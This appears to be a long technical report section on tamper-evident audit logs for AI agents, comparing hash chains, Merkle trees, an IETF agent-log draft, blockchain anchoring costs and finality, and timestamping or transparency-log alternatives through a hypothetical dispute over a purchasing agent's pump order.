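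Crosby and Wallach never trust the party that keeps the log, which fits the pump dispute better than Schneier and Kelsey's assumption that it starts out honest. Whoever adds a record gets a signed root back and must pass it to auditors immediately. The auditors compare the roots they receive and demand consistency proofs. At least one auditor must be honest, and every root must have some chance of being audited, because the company could freely tamper with the records under a root it knew nobody would check.

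Finding willing auditors may be harder than any of the mathematics. A supplier has good reason to check the log of a customer that owes it money for 4,000 pumps, but much less reason to run auditing software all year for every customer that might dispute an invoice.

The computing costs are modest. Crosby and Wallach collected four million log events from thirteen of their department's servers and replayed them twenty times to make a log of 80 million. They measured the following on a 2.4 GHz desktop processor:

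| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Average proof for a randomly chosen event | 3,100 bytes (about 800 MB for a hash chain) |
| Events added per second on one core, with signatures | 1,750 |
| The same, with signing moved to other hardware | 10,500 |
| Proofs per second for recent events held in memory | 8,600 |
| Proofs per second for events anywhere in the log | 32 |
| Storage for the log and for the tree | 14.0 GB and 13.6 GB |

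A purchasing agent that writes one record per second would use a tiny part of this capacity. The test used SHA-1, an older hash function with 20-byte digests that is no longer collision resistant. A log built today should use a stronger function, which would make its proofs somewhat longer. The rate of 32 proofs per second was slow because the disk took time to find old events, and newer drives would find them faster.

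The supplier might also want to know whether the company has left out another order. An extended version of the design adds to each point in the tree a summary of the records below it, such as the largest order. To list every order above 1,000 pumps, the company opens only the branches whose largest order is above 1,000. The summaries of the unopened branches prove that it hasn't skipped any. The method fails if an order entered the log with the wrong label.

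### Agent Audit Trail, a proposed format for agents' logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) applies hash chains to AI agents. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual draft with no working group. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF allows citing one only as work in progress. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

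Every record is a JSON object with twelve required fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the record | `record_id`, `session_id`, `parent_record_id` |
| Identify the agent | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `trust_level` |
| Describe the event | `timestamp`, `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome`, `record_phase` |
| Link to the previous record | `prev_hash` |

Action types include tool calls, decisions, delegations to other agents and errors. The `record_phase` field gives the order of events, so a record marked `pre_execution` should date from before the action, which is meant to show that a permission check came first. However, the software that writes the log supplies both the label and the timestamp, so a dishonest operator could add them after the action.

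The chain follows the rule from the five-record example, but each digest is stored one record later. The `prev_hash` field holds the SHA-256 digest of the whole previous record in a canonical JSON format, including that record's own `prev_hash`. An edit to record 3 therefore causes a mismatch at record 4. A session opens with a record that should include a digest of the agent's configuration, and it should close with one that contains a `session_hash` computed from all the links. In Sharif's example, a £500 payment takes six records and 1.2 seconds.

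Sharif recommends, but does not require, storing each session hash in a separate append-only system and having someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only copy of the log. Signatures, outside timestamps and the model's name are optional. An operator could therefore meet every requirement, keep the entire log on its own server, and rewrite it later.

Each session also has its own chain, which starts from an empty value. The manufacturer could therefore delete the whole session in which its agent ordered the pumps, and every other session would still pass verification. A second chain linking the final hashes of successive sessions would reveal the deletion, as long as someone outside the company kept a copy of that chain's latest hash.

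The format doesn't use a Merkle tree, so proving that a session hash covers a particular record requires every link in the session. This hardly matters for six records, but if the purchasing agent's session lasted a full day, the links would take up about 2.8 MB, compared with 544 bytes for a Merkle proof.

The records don't contain the order itself either. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids including raw inputs and outputs in the records and stores their digests instead. The record of the pump order would hold a digest of the instructions sent to the ordering tool. The number 4,000 would appear only in a separate file that the company has to keep and produce.

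Deleted records create another weakness. If a person has a legal right to have their data erased, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original digest, so that software can accept the break in the chain. The company couldn't use this to change the order from 4,000 to 400, but it could erase the order and claim that it was responding to a privacy request. The next record commits only to the original record, not to the tombstone, so the company could also change the stated reason for the deletion later.

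Others at the IETF are taking a different approach to the same problem. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group in May because existing logs do not connect a user's intentions, the permissions an agent received and its actions across several organisations. A related IETF architecture draft would pass this context from one system to the next. That could matter a great deal for the pumps if the manufacturer's agent had delegated the order to a broker's agent. The number in the order might have changed on the way, and each company would have only its own part of the record.

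## Recording a log's commitment on a blockchain

A saved log head can settle the pump dispute only if somebody other than the manufacturer kept it in March. The supplier could have kept one, but it expected no trouble. Anchoring means placing a log's commitment on a ledger that the operator does not control, so an outside copy exists even if nobody thought to ask for one. Bindschaedler and colleagues see this as the main reason to use a public blockchain, because two firms can check a record without first agreeing on whose server to trust. The firms still need to agree in advance on which blockchain address belongs to the manufacturer.

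### How the Flight Recorder anchors a log

The Agent Flight Recorder splits each logged event into two parts. The payload holds the full content, such as the text of the pump order, and stays off the blockchain. The event record is a short entry with a sequence number, the tool's name, the time, and digests of the payload and the previous record. Only event records enter the hash chain and the Merkle trees.

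A separate program, the anchorer, then takes four steps:

1. It collects records into a batch, or epoch. The main tests used 100 records per epoch.
2. It builds a Merkle tree over the records' digests. The root for epoch *t* is *M<sub>t</sub>*.
3. It combines that root with the previous epoch's result: *R<sub>t</sub>* = H(*M<sub>t</sub>* || *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>). The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier result.
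4. It sends the 32-byte *R<sub>t</sub>*, called the epoch root, to a smart contract, with a pointer to the previous one.

The purchasing agent writes one record per second, so each epoch would last 100 seconds and a day would have 864 epochs. Linking the epoch roots protects against the deletion of a whole epoch. If the company deleted the epoch in which its agent ordered the pumps, the next anchored root would point back to a root that the company could no longer produce.

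The company can still rewrite records written since the last anchor unnoticed, because they have no outside copy. This compromise window lasts up to 100 seconds here, plus the time the blockchain takes to accept the entry. The company could deliberately lengthen it by anchoring late, so someone has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

### What the verifier checks

In June, the manufacturer gives the supplier's expert the record of the pump order and its Merkle proof. A tree of 100 records has seven levels, so the proof contains seven digests, or 224 bytes. The expert then works through these checks:

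1. Find out which contract and which sender address belong to the manufacturer's recorder.
2. Hash the record and combine it with the seven digests to get *M<sub>t</sub>*.
3. Combine *M<sub>t</sub>* with the previous epoch root and compare the result with the root on the blockchain.
4. Check that each anchored root points to the one before it.
5. If the company has also disclosed the payload, decrypt it, hash it and compare the result with the payload digest in the record.

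The first four checks show that the record is unchanged, but the expert needs the payload to see whether the agent ordered 400 pumps or 4,000. If the company has lost the payload or refuses to hand it over, the expert cannot recover it from the blockchain.

### The tamper test

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which kinds of tampering each layer of the design detects. They generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and applied each kind of tampering at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end.

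| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Sealed Merkle epochs | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figure means that the hash chain caught changes at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the final record because no later record contained that record's digest. If the researchers had picked positions at random from the whole log, the chain would have caught about 99.99% of edits.

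These figures overstate the protection a hash chain gives, because the simulated attacker changed one record and left everything else alone. An attacker who also recomputed the later digests would have passed the chain check every time. An attacker who could replace the sealed roots would also pass the Merkle epoch check, and the manufacturer could do this because it runs the recorder. So in the pump dispute, the 100% figure for sealed epochs also depends on anchoring.

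For the fork test, the researchers anchored one version of the log, made a second version with a separate recorder and compared the second version's roots with the anchored ones. All ten forks failed to match. Without an anchor, each version passed when checked on its own.

More data probably wouldn't change these percentages, because an altered record practically always has a different digest. A more serious limitation is that the study didn't test signed digests or timestamping services, which might have caught the same forks at lower cost.

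### What consensus adds

Once a root is in a final block, many unrelated nodes hold a copy that the manufacturer cannot withdraw. A signed file on the company's website gives less protection. *BVI* (2026), a design for checking identity claims, points out that whoever serves such a file can silently revert to an older version. A transparency log can also expose such a switch, as *BVI* acknowledges, but then somebody has to monitor the log's operator.

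The blockchain also shows the latest time at which the record could have been created. Brömme dates an anchor from when the entry is verifiably on the chain and, on chains that have finality, has become final. If the root covering the pump order became final at 14:05 on 12 March, the record existed by then, though the company could have written it a week earlier.

To show that a record was not written before a certain time, the company has to include something in it that nobody could have known earlier. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) suggests signing the output of a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes an unpredictable number at regular times. If the order record contained the beacon's number from 14:00, the company must have written the record between 14:00 and 14:05.

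### Why the order on the chain can mislead

Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends its order at 14:03, the supplier's agent confirms it at 14:04, and each firm anchors its own log. The supplier's root may reach the blockchain first, perhaps because its epoch closed sooner or the supplier paid a higher fee. Brömme also mentions network delays and the availability of the anchoring service as possible causes. Someone who saw only the blockchain might conclude that the supplier confirmed the order before the manufacturer sent it.

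Within one log, sequence numbers show the order in which the recorder wrote the entries. The Flight Recorder sends simultaneous tool calls through a single writer, which has to record one first, but it can tag them as a group so that investigators don't infer too much from their order.

If the order and its confirmation are in separate logs, the confirmation could include the digest of the order record. Nobody could have computed that digest before the order record existed, so the confirmation must have come later. The Flight Recorder has a field for such links when one agent delegates work to another. The link doesn't prove that the order caused the confirmation, since the supplier's agent might have confirmed the order because of a phone call between two managers.

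### Validators and their software

On proof-of-stake blockchains, nodes called validators vote on blocks. A block typically becomes final when validators with more than two-thirds of the stake have signed it, so two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake sign both. Similarly, in *Cambium* (2026), a design in which participants build a shared root together, conflicting final roots mean that at least a third of the nodes are dishonest. A pump manufacturer is unlikely to control a third of the stake on a large public chain, but it might be able to afford that share on a small one.

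Validators also need correct software. On 14 January 2026, a bug led validators on the Sui blockchain to compute different results from the same transactions. Sui Foundation's *Sui Mainnet Network Stall Resolution* (2026) explains that validators holding more than a third of the stake were signing a different digest, so no version could become final and the network stopped for about six hours. The foundation describes stopping as the intended response, because continuing would have risked finalising inconsistent records.

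Sui stopped three more times on 28 and 29 May. Sui (2026) attributes these outages to software bugs and reports that the network reversed no committed transactions. Existing anchors would have been safe, but the purchasing agent would have written 23,400 records during the longest outage, which lasted about six and a half hours. The company could have altered any of those records before the network returned.

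Other chains have reversed blocks. In April 2026, attackers exploited a bug that let older Litecoin software accept an invalid transaction. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* reports that the network split for more than three hours and then replaced 13 blocks. ForkLog quotes Litecoin's representatives as saying that valid transactions from the period remained unchanged. If so, a valid transaction recording a log's commitment should have survived, though possibly in a different block.

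Some designs measure an anchor's safety by counting blocks. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026), whose anchoring method resembles the Flight Recorder's, treats an anchor as practically unchangeable once enough later blocks, called confirmations, have been built on top of its block. A common rule of thumb is six. In the Litecoin case, an expert who waited for six confirmations could have relied on a block that later disappeared from the chain.

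Ethereum reduces this risk by having several independent programs for running a node. Ethereum's *Post Fusaka issues summary* describes a fault in one of them, Prysm, that halted nodes and slowed block delivery. Operators fixed it by restarting with a different setting, and the network recovered quickly.

Validators on a public chain can also act together at short notice. On 30 November 2026, the Cosmos Hub blockchain stopped because of a critical security flaw. According to Pingoru's *Figment* (2026), which reproduces a validator's notice, the company Cosmos Labs had asked all validators to stop, and planned to restart the chain eight hours after validators with 67% of the voting power had stopped. Stopping was probably the right decision, but it means that anyone relying on the chain relies partly on one company's judgement in an emergency.

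### Rollups

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend anchoring on a rollup, a cheaper blockchain that processes transactions itself and posts summaries to a main chain such as Ethereum. Many rollups depend on a single sequencer, the computer that orders transactions. On rollups that support it, the manufacturer could submit its anchors through the main chain if the sequencer failed to include them.

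A rollup can also drop entries that it has already accepted. Starknet (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a software bug led its sequencer to execute a transaction incorrectly. The team discarded all activity between 09:24 and 09:42 UTC, and the network stayed down until 14:17. The incorrect result never became final on Ethereum, because Starknet has to prove that its results are correct before that happens.

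If the manufacturer had anchored the pump order at 09:30 that morning, the entry would have disappeared from the blockchain. The company would have had to notice the loss and send the root again after 14:17, making the order's latest possible creation time nearly five hours later. A dishonest company could also have changed the order before sending a new root.

Starknet had reversed blocks before. In an earlier outage, staff intervened manually and skipped some of the usual automatic checks, which led to two conflicting blocks (Starknet, 2025). A rollup anchor is therefore best treated as provisional until the corresponding summary is final on the main chain.

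### The contract, the key and the verifier's connection

Some smart contracts have an administrator who can replace their code. If the manufacturer held the administrator's key, it could install code that returns a different root for March. The original transaction would remain in the blockchain's history, but an expert who only queried the contract would get the new root. The Flight Recorder's contract is short enough to read in full, and the expert should confirm that the code on the blockchain matches the published version. Many rollups also have administrators, who can upgrade the contracts that connect the rollup to the main chain.

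The recorder's private key also needs protection. In the Flight Recorder, if one identity anchors two different roots for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. This stops a company from replacing its history, but someone who stole the key could anchor a false root for the next epoch before the real recorder did, and the genuine root would then look like the forgery. Brömme suggests keeping keys in secure hardware, dividing responsibilities among staff and possibly requiring several key holders to cooperate on each signature.

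A valid anchor shows which address sent it, but not that the address belongs to the manufacturer. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect each operator to publish its contract and sender addresses elsewhere, for example in a signed document. The supplier should get that document before it starts trading, because otherwise the manufacturer could choose in June which address to claim.

Most people also read a blockchain through someone else's node, which may return false or outdated data. During Sui's January outage, nodes kept serving the last certified state. A supplier looking for a new anchor that day could have wrongly accused the manufacturer of failing to send it. The expert can run a node or compare data from several unrelated providers, and should not rely on a link from the manufacturer.

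### A blockchain run by a few partners

Suppose the manufacturer, its logistics subsidiary, the supplier and an auditor each run one node of a permissioned chain. A common rule requires three of the four nodes to sign each block, which is safe if no more than one is dishonest. The manufacturer and its subsidiary could together stop the chain by refusing to sign. They could also sign one block with the supplier and a conflicting block with the auditor, and the deception would last until the supplier and auditor compared their copies. Some permissioned chains use a weaker rule, which tolerates crashed nodes but assumes that none are dishonest.

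The supplier still gains a lot from running a node. Because it has its own copy of every root from March, it doesn't need to trust the other three to know what it received. To convince a court, it would also need the manufacturer's signature on the block, so that the manufacturer couldn't dismiss the copy as a forgery.

A chain run by the partners can confirm entries faster than a public one, but Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, notes that it gives up censorship resistance for this speed. A few partners can more easily refuse to record an entry. The partners also need to decide who will keep the old blocks if the partnership ends, since it may well end over an invoice dispute.

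### Several histories, only one revealed

Anchoring does not stop a company from keeping two logs and later revealing only one. In March, the manufacturer could anchor a log with an order for 4,000 pumps from one address and a log with an order for 400 from another. In June, it could reveal only the address and log with the order for 400. The record, the Merkle proof and the anchored root would all match, and the dates would be genuine. The Flight Recorder's rule about conflicting roots applies only within one identity, so it would not cover logs anchored under separate identities. Its fork test began with a known original, so it did not test a case where the verifier sees only the log the manufacturer chooses to reveal.

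Alimoğlu tries to make this harder with a contract that gives each step of an agent's work an identifier:

*eid<sub>i</sub>* = H(*w* || *i* || H(*x<sub>i</sub>*))

Here *w* is the particular job, *i* is the step and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input to that step. The contract accepts only one commitment per identifier from each recorder, and each commitment must extend that recorder's latest one. In tests, the deployed contract rejected both a second, conflicting claim about the same step and a commitment submitted out of order.

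The company could still get around these rules by using two recorders or by describing the same order as two different jobs. A recorder can also sign two versions while disconnected from the blockchain and submit only one. Alimoğlu tried this, and the contract could not detect it because it never received the second version.

Alimoğlu proposes that whoever assigns the work sign the identifier. In the pump case the manufacturer assigns the work to its own agent, so its signature would add little. The supplier could instead put a unique number in its quote and sign that number together with the address of the manufacturer's recorder. Only a log anchored from that address would then count.

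Another remedy is to have outside witnesses sign the recorder's latest log head and share it with one another. This would reveal a hidden branch if at least one witness were honest and reachable. The witnesses would still need to know which recorder belongs to the agent, or the company could hide its second recorder from them.

The easiest safeguard is probably to exchange digests as Schneier and Kelsey described, adding the recorder's address to the signed order message. The supplier can then also anchor the manufacturer's digest from its own account. *snaproot* (2026), a design for anchoring files, allows several accounts to anchor the same digest. The earliest confirmed entry sets the latest time the file could have been created, and later entries remain visible as separate evidence.

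### Current projects

Both agent-log contracts discussed here run on test networks. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, an Ethereum rollup. Alimoğlu's contract is on Sepolia, a public test network for Ethereum. Coins on test networks have no real value, so these networks are useful for checking that a contract works but are a poor place to keep evidence for a legal dispute.

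Alimoğlu's deployment records a three-step process in which a language model answers a question, a search program retrieves relevant paragraphs, and a tool fetches a random number. For each step, the contract stores digests of the input, the output and the context, such as the model version. It also stores a digest of the rule for judging whether a repeated run is close enough to the original. In one test, the recorder was briefly disconnected from the network and held three commitments until it reconnected. They arrived in the right order, but the blockchain could not show when the recorder had made them.

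EconoTimes' *Mysten President Kevin Boon to Lead* (2026) reports that Evan Cheng, a co-founder of Mysten Labs, the company that originally developed Sui, will run a new AI unit. The unit will develop "agent-trust products" and infrastructure tied to Sui and to Walrus, a storage network. According to Sui's website, there should be proof that an agent used authorised data and followed approved policies. A ledger can directly help only with the proof about data. A customer that anchors its logs on Sui should plan for outages like those in January and May, perhaps by sending the same roots to a second blockchain.

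## What on-chain recording costs and how long it takes

An operator that anchors its log pays a blockchain fee each time it closes an epoch. It can save money by anchoring less often, but then more of the recent records can still be rewritten.

### The price of one anchor

Ethereum and similar chains measure computation and storage in gas. The sender pays for gas in ether, Ethereum's coin:

cost = gas used × gas price × price of ether

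Gas prices are usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an average of 91,800 gas per anchor in their test on Base. Storage probably accounts for most of this. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) gives 21,000 gas for a plain transfer and 22,100 for writing to a new 32-byte storage slot. A contract that fills three slots with the root, the pointer, and the sender's address and time would use 87,300 gas, including the 21,000, before doing anything else.

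The researchers assumed a gas price of 30 gwei and an ether price of $2,500:

91,800 × 30 × 10<sup>−9</sup> × $2,500 = $6.885

For a rollup, they assumed a gas price of 0.01 gwei, which gives a cost of about $0.0023. The table shows their results for 100,000 records, which the purchasing agent produces in about 28 hours. The last column shows the Ethereum cost recalculated with late-2026 prices of 0.062 gwei for gas and $1,328 for ether.

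| Records per epoch | Compromise window | Anchors | Ethereum, paper's prices | Rollup, paper's prices | Ethereum, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 | $75.58 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 | $15.12 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 | $7.56 |
| 500 | 8.3 minutes | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 | $1.51 |
| 1,000 | 16.7 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 | $0.76 |

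The cost depends on the number of anchors, not on how many records each one covers. A company with a thousand agents could therefore put all the agents' epoch roots into one Merkle tree and pay a single fee to anchor the top digest. Each inclusion proof would need ten more digests.

### The same anchors at late-2026 prices

Mainnet, Ethereum's main chain, is now much cheaper to use than the researchers assumed. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide on Ethereum's website, says that a default gas price of 10 to 30 gwei is out of date and that the average in April was about 0.5 gwei. It credits three upgrades, which, among other changes, gave rollups a separate, cheaper space for their data. By 26 November the median was 0.062 gwei, according to CoinLab. Ether has also lost value, closing at $1,328 on 5 December after trading above $3,000 earlier in the year, according to 24/7 Wall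 St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026).

The purchasing agent's 864 epochs a day each need an anchor:

| Assumed prices | One anchor | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum in the paper (30 gwei, $2,500) | $6.89 | $5,949 | $2.17 million |
| Ethereum, April 2026 (0.5 gwei, $2,350) | $0.11 | $93 | $34,000 |
| Ethereum, late 2026 (0.062 gwei, $1,328) | $0.0076 | $6.53 | $2,380 |
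| Rollup in the paper (0.01 gwei, $2,500) | $0.0023 | $1.98 | $724 |
| Base's minimum, late 2026 (0.005 gwei, $1,328) | $0.0006 | $0.53 | $192 |

The two rollup rows leave out the fee for posting data to Ethereum.

Anchoring a purchasing log on mainnet every 100 seconds costs $6.53 a day at late-2026 prices, but would be unreasonably expensive at the paper's prices. Mainnet's gas price was about 12 times Base's minimum, not the 3,000 times the paper assumed. The manufacturer could reasonably pay the extra cost of mainnet to avoid depending on a rollup's sequencer.

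The manufacturer should still budget for much higher fees, because the network was quiet in late November. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026) reports that weekly revenue fell 88% in four weeks. If lower gas prices explained the whole fall, the manufacturer's anchors would have cost about $54 a day four weeks earlier, at the same ether price.

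The amount of gas per anchor may change too. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Ethereum's next upgrade will bring new gas charges to a test network in mid-December. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* predicts that the upgrade will lower fees overall, but an application that mostly writes to storage may save less than average.

### The fee missing from the rollup figure

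Optimism, another Ethereum rollup, gives this formula for its total fee:

total fee = operator fee + gas used × (base fee + priority fee) + L1 data fee

The network sets the base fee according to demand, and the priority fee is an optional tip. The L1 fee pays for publishing the transaction's data on Ethereum, the main chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' figure of $0.0023 covers only the gas fee for running the transaction. According to Base, the L1 fee is typically higher than that fee. If so, including it would more than double the paper's rollup costs.

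That guidance may be out of date for small transactions. An anchor might be about 200 bytes and would compress poorly because digests look random. With Optimism's default setting and a gas price of 0.062 gwei, the part of the data fee tied to Ethereum's gas price would total about 1 gwei, whereas executing the same transaction at Base's minimum price costs 459 gwei.

The rest of the data fee varies with the price of blobs, the separate space on Ethereum where rollups post their data. Maldonado (2026), in *Ethereum se tensa, los blobs suben 400% y los rollups pagan*, reports that this price rose by 400% on 4 October. The paper's rollup figure omits the data fee, so the full cost is harder to predict, and on an expensive day the fee could make up most of it.

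### Work on the agent's own machine

The recorder also takes some time and disk space on the agent's computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured both in a Python prototype with 10,000 artificial events, adding one layer at a time:

| Layers in use | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events take at least | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
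| Hash chain added | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| Merkle epochs added | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Anchoring added | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The paper describes the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event, but these totals include plain logging. An agent that already keeps a plain log would need about 27 more microseconds and 240 more bytes per event.

The hash chain adds nearly all of the median time, which the researchers attribute to SHA-256 and to keeping track of the links. Hashing is probably a small part of this, because a processor that hashes 500 MB per second needs about one microsecond for a record of this size. If so, a version in a faster programming language would cut the time considerably.

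The slow outliers occur when the recorder seals an epoch. At every hundredth event, it builds a Merkle tree and, in the full system, also signs a blockchain transaction. A production recorder could do the signing in the background. Even without that change, sealing would delay the purchasing agent by 30 milliseconds every 100 seconds. The agent's log would grow by about 44 MB a day.

The researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding agents, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median time. The sample is small, but the overhead would have to be thousands of times larger to matter to an agent that waits for websites and language models.

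### Why the weights stay off the chain

A ledger holds a digest of a model because storing the weights themselves would be wildly impractical. The manufacturer's 140 GB of weights would fill 4.375 billion storage slots:

4.375 × 10<sup>9</sup> slots × 22,100 gas = 9.67 × 10<sup>13</sup> gas

This comes to about $8 million at the late-2026 prices above and $7.3 billion at the paper's prices. Neither figure includes the extra gas for sending the data.

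Block space is the firmer limit. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* gives a maximum of 60 million gas per block, so the weights would fill 1.6 million blocks. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so recording the weights would take 224 days if the blocks held no other transactions. A single transaction can use at most 16.78 million gas, enough to store about 24 KB, so the company would have to send nearly six million transactions. The next upgrade could eventually allow about 200 million gas per block, which would cut the time to 67 days.

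The $8 million estimate is also unrealistic, because the gas price would not stay at 0.062 gwei. Ethereum raises its base fee by up to 12.5% after a full block, so 53 full blocks in a row would raise the fee from 0.062 to over 30 gwei in under eleven minutes, before the upload had progressed far.

Publishing the model's digest instead costs less than a cent.

### Inclusion and finality

An anchor takes effect in stages. Inclusion means that the transaction is in a block, and finality means that the network treats the block as irreversible. Approximate times in normal conditions are:

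| Chain | Inclusion | Finality | Records the agent writes before finality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 10 minutes | 1 hour, by convention | 3,600 |
| Ethereum | 30 seconds | 15 minutes | 900 |
| Base (rollup) | 0.2 seconds | 20 minutes | 1,200 |
| Sui (fast chain) | under 1 second | under 1 second | 1 at most |

Bitcoin has no formal point of finality, so the one-hour figure is based on the rule of thumb of six confirmations, and Bitcoin aims for one block every ten minutes. For Ethereum, the 30-second figure is an estimate from Etherscan's *Ethereum Gas Tracker*, and the 15-minute figure comes from Chainstack's *Base transaction lifecycle* (2026).

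Base has produced a block every 200 milliseconds since 5 November, according to its *Configuration Changelog*. Once a transaction is in one of these blocks, the sequencer has accepted it and sent it to other nodes, but it is not yet on Ethereum. A batch containing the transaction reaches Ethereum in roughly two minutes according to Base's *transaction finality*, or five to ten minutes according to Chainstack. The batch becomes final on Ethereum after about 20 minutes.

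Base also reports that fewer than 0.00000002% of its transactions have been reorganised out of its chain. The supplier could treat an anchor as good evidence within seconds and wait for finality before relying on it in a dispute. Sui removes most of the wait, but its long outages in 2026 show that its usual time to finality is not guaranteed.

These stages limit what the manufacturer gains from very short epochs. Cutting an epoch from 100 seconds to 10 makes anchoring ten times as expensive, but on Ethereum it shortens the longest wait for a final record only from about 17 minutes to about 15.5. The shorter epoch still helps protect against the manufacturer itself, because a root is hard to take back once it is public, even before it is final.

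### Waiting before acting

The purchasing agent acts once a second, and the anchorer normally works in the background. If the agent orders 4,000 pumps by mistake, the supplier may receive the order a minute or more before any trace of it reaches a blockchain. Anchoring cannot stop the order, but it helps people establish later what the log contained.

This only works if the agent has to wait. The agent would record the proposed order, close the epoch early, and hold the order until the anchor was final. It couldn't do this for every action, because waiting 15 minutes after each one would cut its daily total from 86,400 actions to 96. But a 15-minute delay matters little for a large order of pumps that take three weeks to arrive.

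The wait is useful only if someone checks the order in the meantime, such as a manager who reviews the quantity. The supplier could also refuse to ship until it had seen final anchors for the order and the manager's approval. That would make the rule hard for the manufacturer to skip and show that the approval existed before the goods left.

If the agent waited only for inclusion in one of Base's 200-millisecond blocks, it could keep up its usual pace, but each action would depend on trusting the sequencer. Each action would also need its own anchor, or 86,400 anchors a day, which would cost about $53 at Base's minimum price before data fees.

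### What widens the compromise window

The windows in the first table assume a steady flow of records, but real agents work in bursts, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. If the purchasing agent wrote one record a minute overnight, an epoch of 100 records would stay open for an hour and 40 minutes. An order placed at the start of that epoch could be rewritten until the epoch closed. The recorder should therefore close an epoch after 100 records or 100 seconds, whichever comes first.

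Fee spikes can delay an anchor that the recorder sent on time. An Ethereum sender sets a maximum fee, and the transaction cannot enter a block while the base fee is above it. The base fee can rise 12.5% per block, which is enough to increase it tenfold in four minutes. Ethereum also processes each account's transactions in order, so one stuck anchor holds up all the later ones. If the delay lasted two hours, the company could rewrite 7,200 records.

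Rollups can also delay or reject transactions. Base warns that it sometimes throttles the data it sends to Ethereum, which can delay a transaction regardless of its tip. On Optimism, senders cannot cap the data fee, and the network rejects transactions from accounts that cannot cover the worst-case cost. An anchorer with a low account balance could therefore have its transactions rejected when fees rise.

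Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a recorder could lengthen its epochs when fees rise. This would save money, but it would let a dishonest manager wait for a day with high fees to alter the log. At late-2026 prices, the manufacturer would do better to set a high maximum fee, since even a tenfold rise in fees would bring the bill to only $65 a day.

Because the epoch roots are linked, a backlog after a delay could be cleared cheaply by anchoring only the newest root, which would cover every epoch in it. The verifier would have to accept the gap in the sequence, and to check a record from a missing epoch, it would need the Merkle roots for the missing epochs.

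A company can also delay on purpose and blame the fees. The supplier can test that excuse, because past base fees are public. If the anchors stopped for two hours on a day when gas stayed at 0.06 gwei, high fees were not the reason. The two firms could agree in advance on the longest permitted gap, say ten minutes, and on how much weight to give records from a longer one. Someone still has to watch for gaps as they happen. If the supplier first looks in June, it can see that the March anchor was late, but by then someone has had time to change the log.

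## Transparency logs and timestamping services as alternatives to a blockchain

To settle the pump dispute, the supplier's expert needs a log head from March that the manufacturer could not have changed since. A blockchain can hold one, but so can a timestamping company, a write-once disk, the supplier's own mail archive or a public log with a named operator, all without gas fees.

### Timestamps, signed digests and write-once storage

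A timestamping authority works like the simple dating service that Haber and Stornetta started from. Most authorities follow RFC 3161, a 2001 internet standard. The manufacturer sends its latest log head and gets back a signed token containing the head, the time and a serial number. In June the expert recomputes the head from the company's log, compares it with the one in the token and checks the authority's signature.

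A timestamping service can sign a false date. It also doesn't have to publish a list of its tokens, so the manufacturer could get valid tokens for two versions of its log and throw one set away. Using two unrelated services makes a false date less likely but doesn't stop the manufacturer from timestamping two versions.

The manufacturer can use signed digests without relying on any authority. It signs its log head every evening and emails it to the supplier, who then has a copy that the manufacturer cannot withdraw. The manufacturer could still email a different head to its auditor, and neither recipient would notice until they compared the two heads.

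A cloud company can also produce the digests. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's cloud account, makes digest files for its logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that this requires trusting Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Amazon would not be a party to the pump dispute, so its digests would be useful evidence of anything the agent did through that account.

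Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting it before a set date. This stops an employee from editing old records, but the company that owns the storage could still write a different log to a second device and discard the original.

### How Certificate Transparency works

A transparency log makes it much harder to keep a second version, because outsiders can read the whole log. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces it to 2011, when someone hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false ones. Certificate Transparency cannot prevent this, but it lets a website's owner find out:

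1. The issuer sends each new certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the blog Educated Guesswork describes as a promise to add the certificate soon.
3. The log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and periodically signs a tree head, which contains the tree's size and root.
4. Browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from enough logs.
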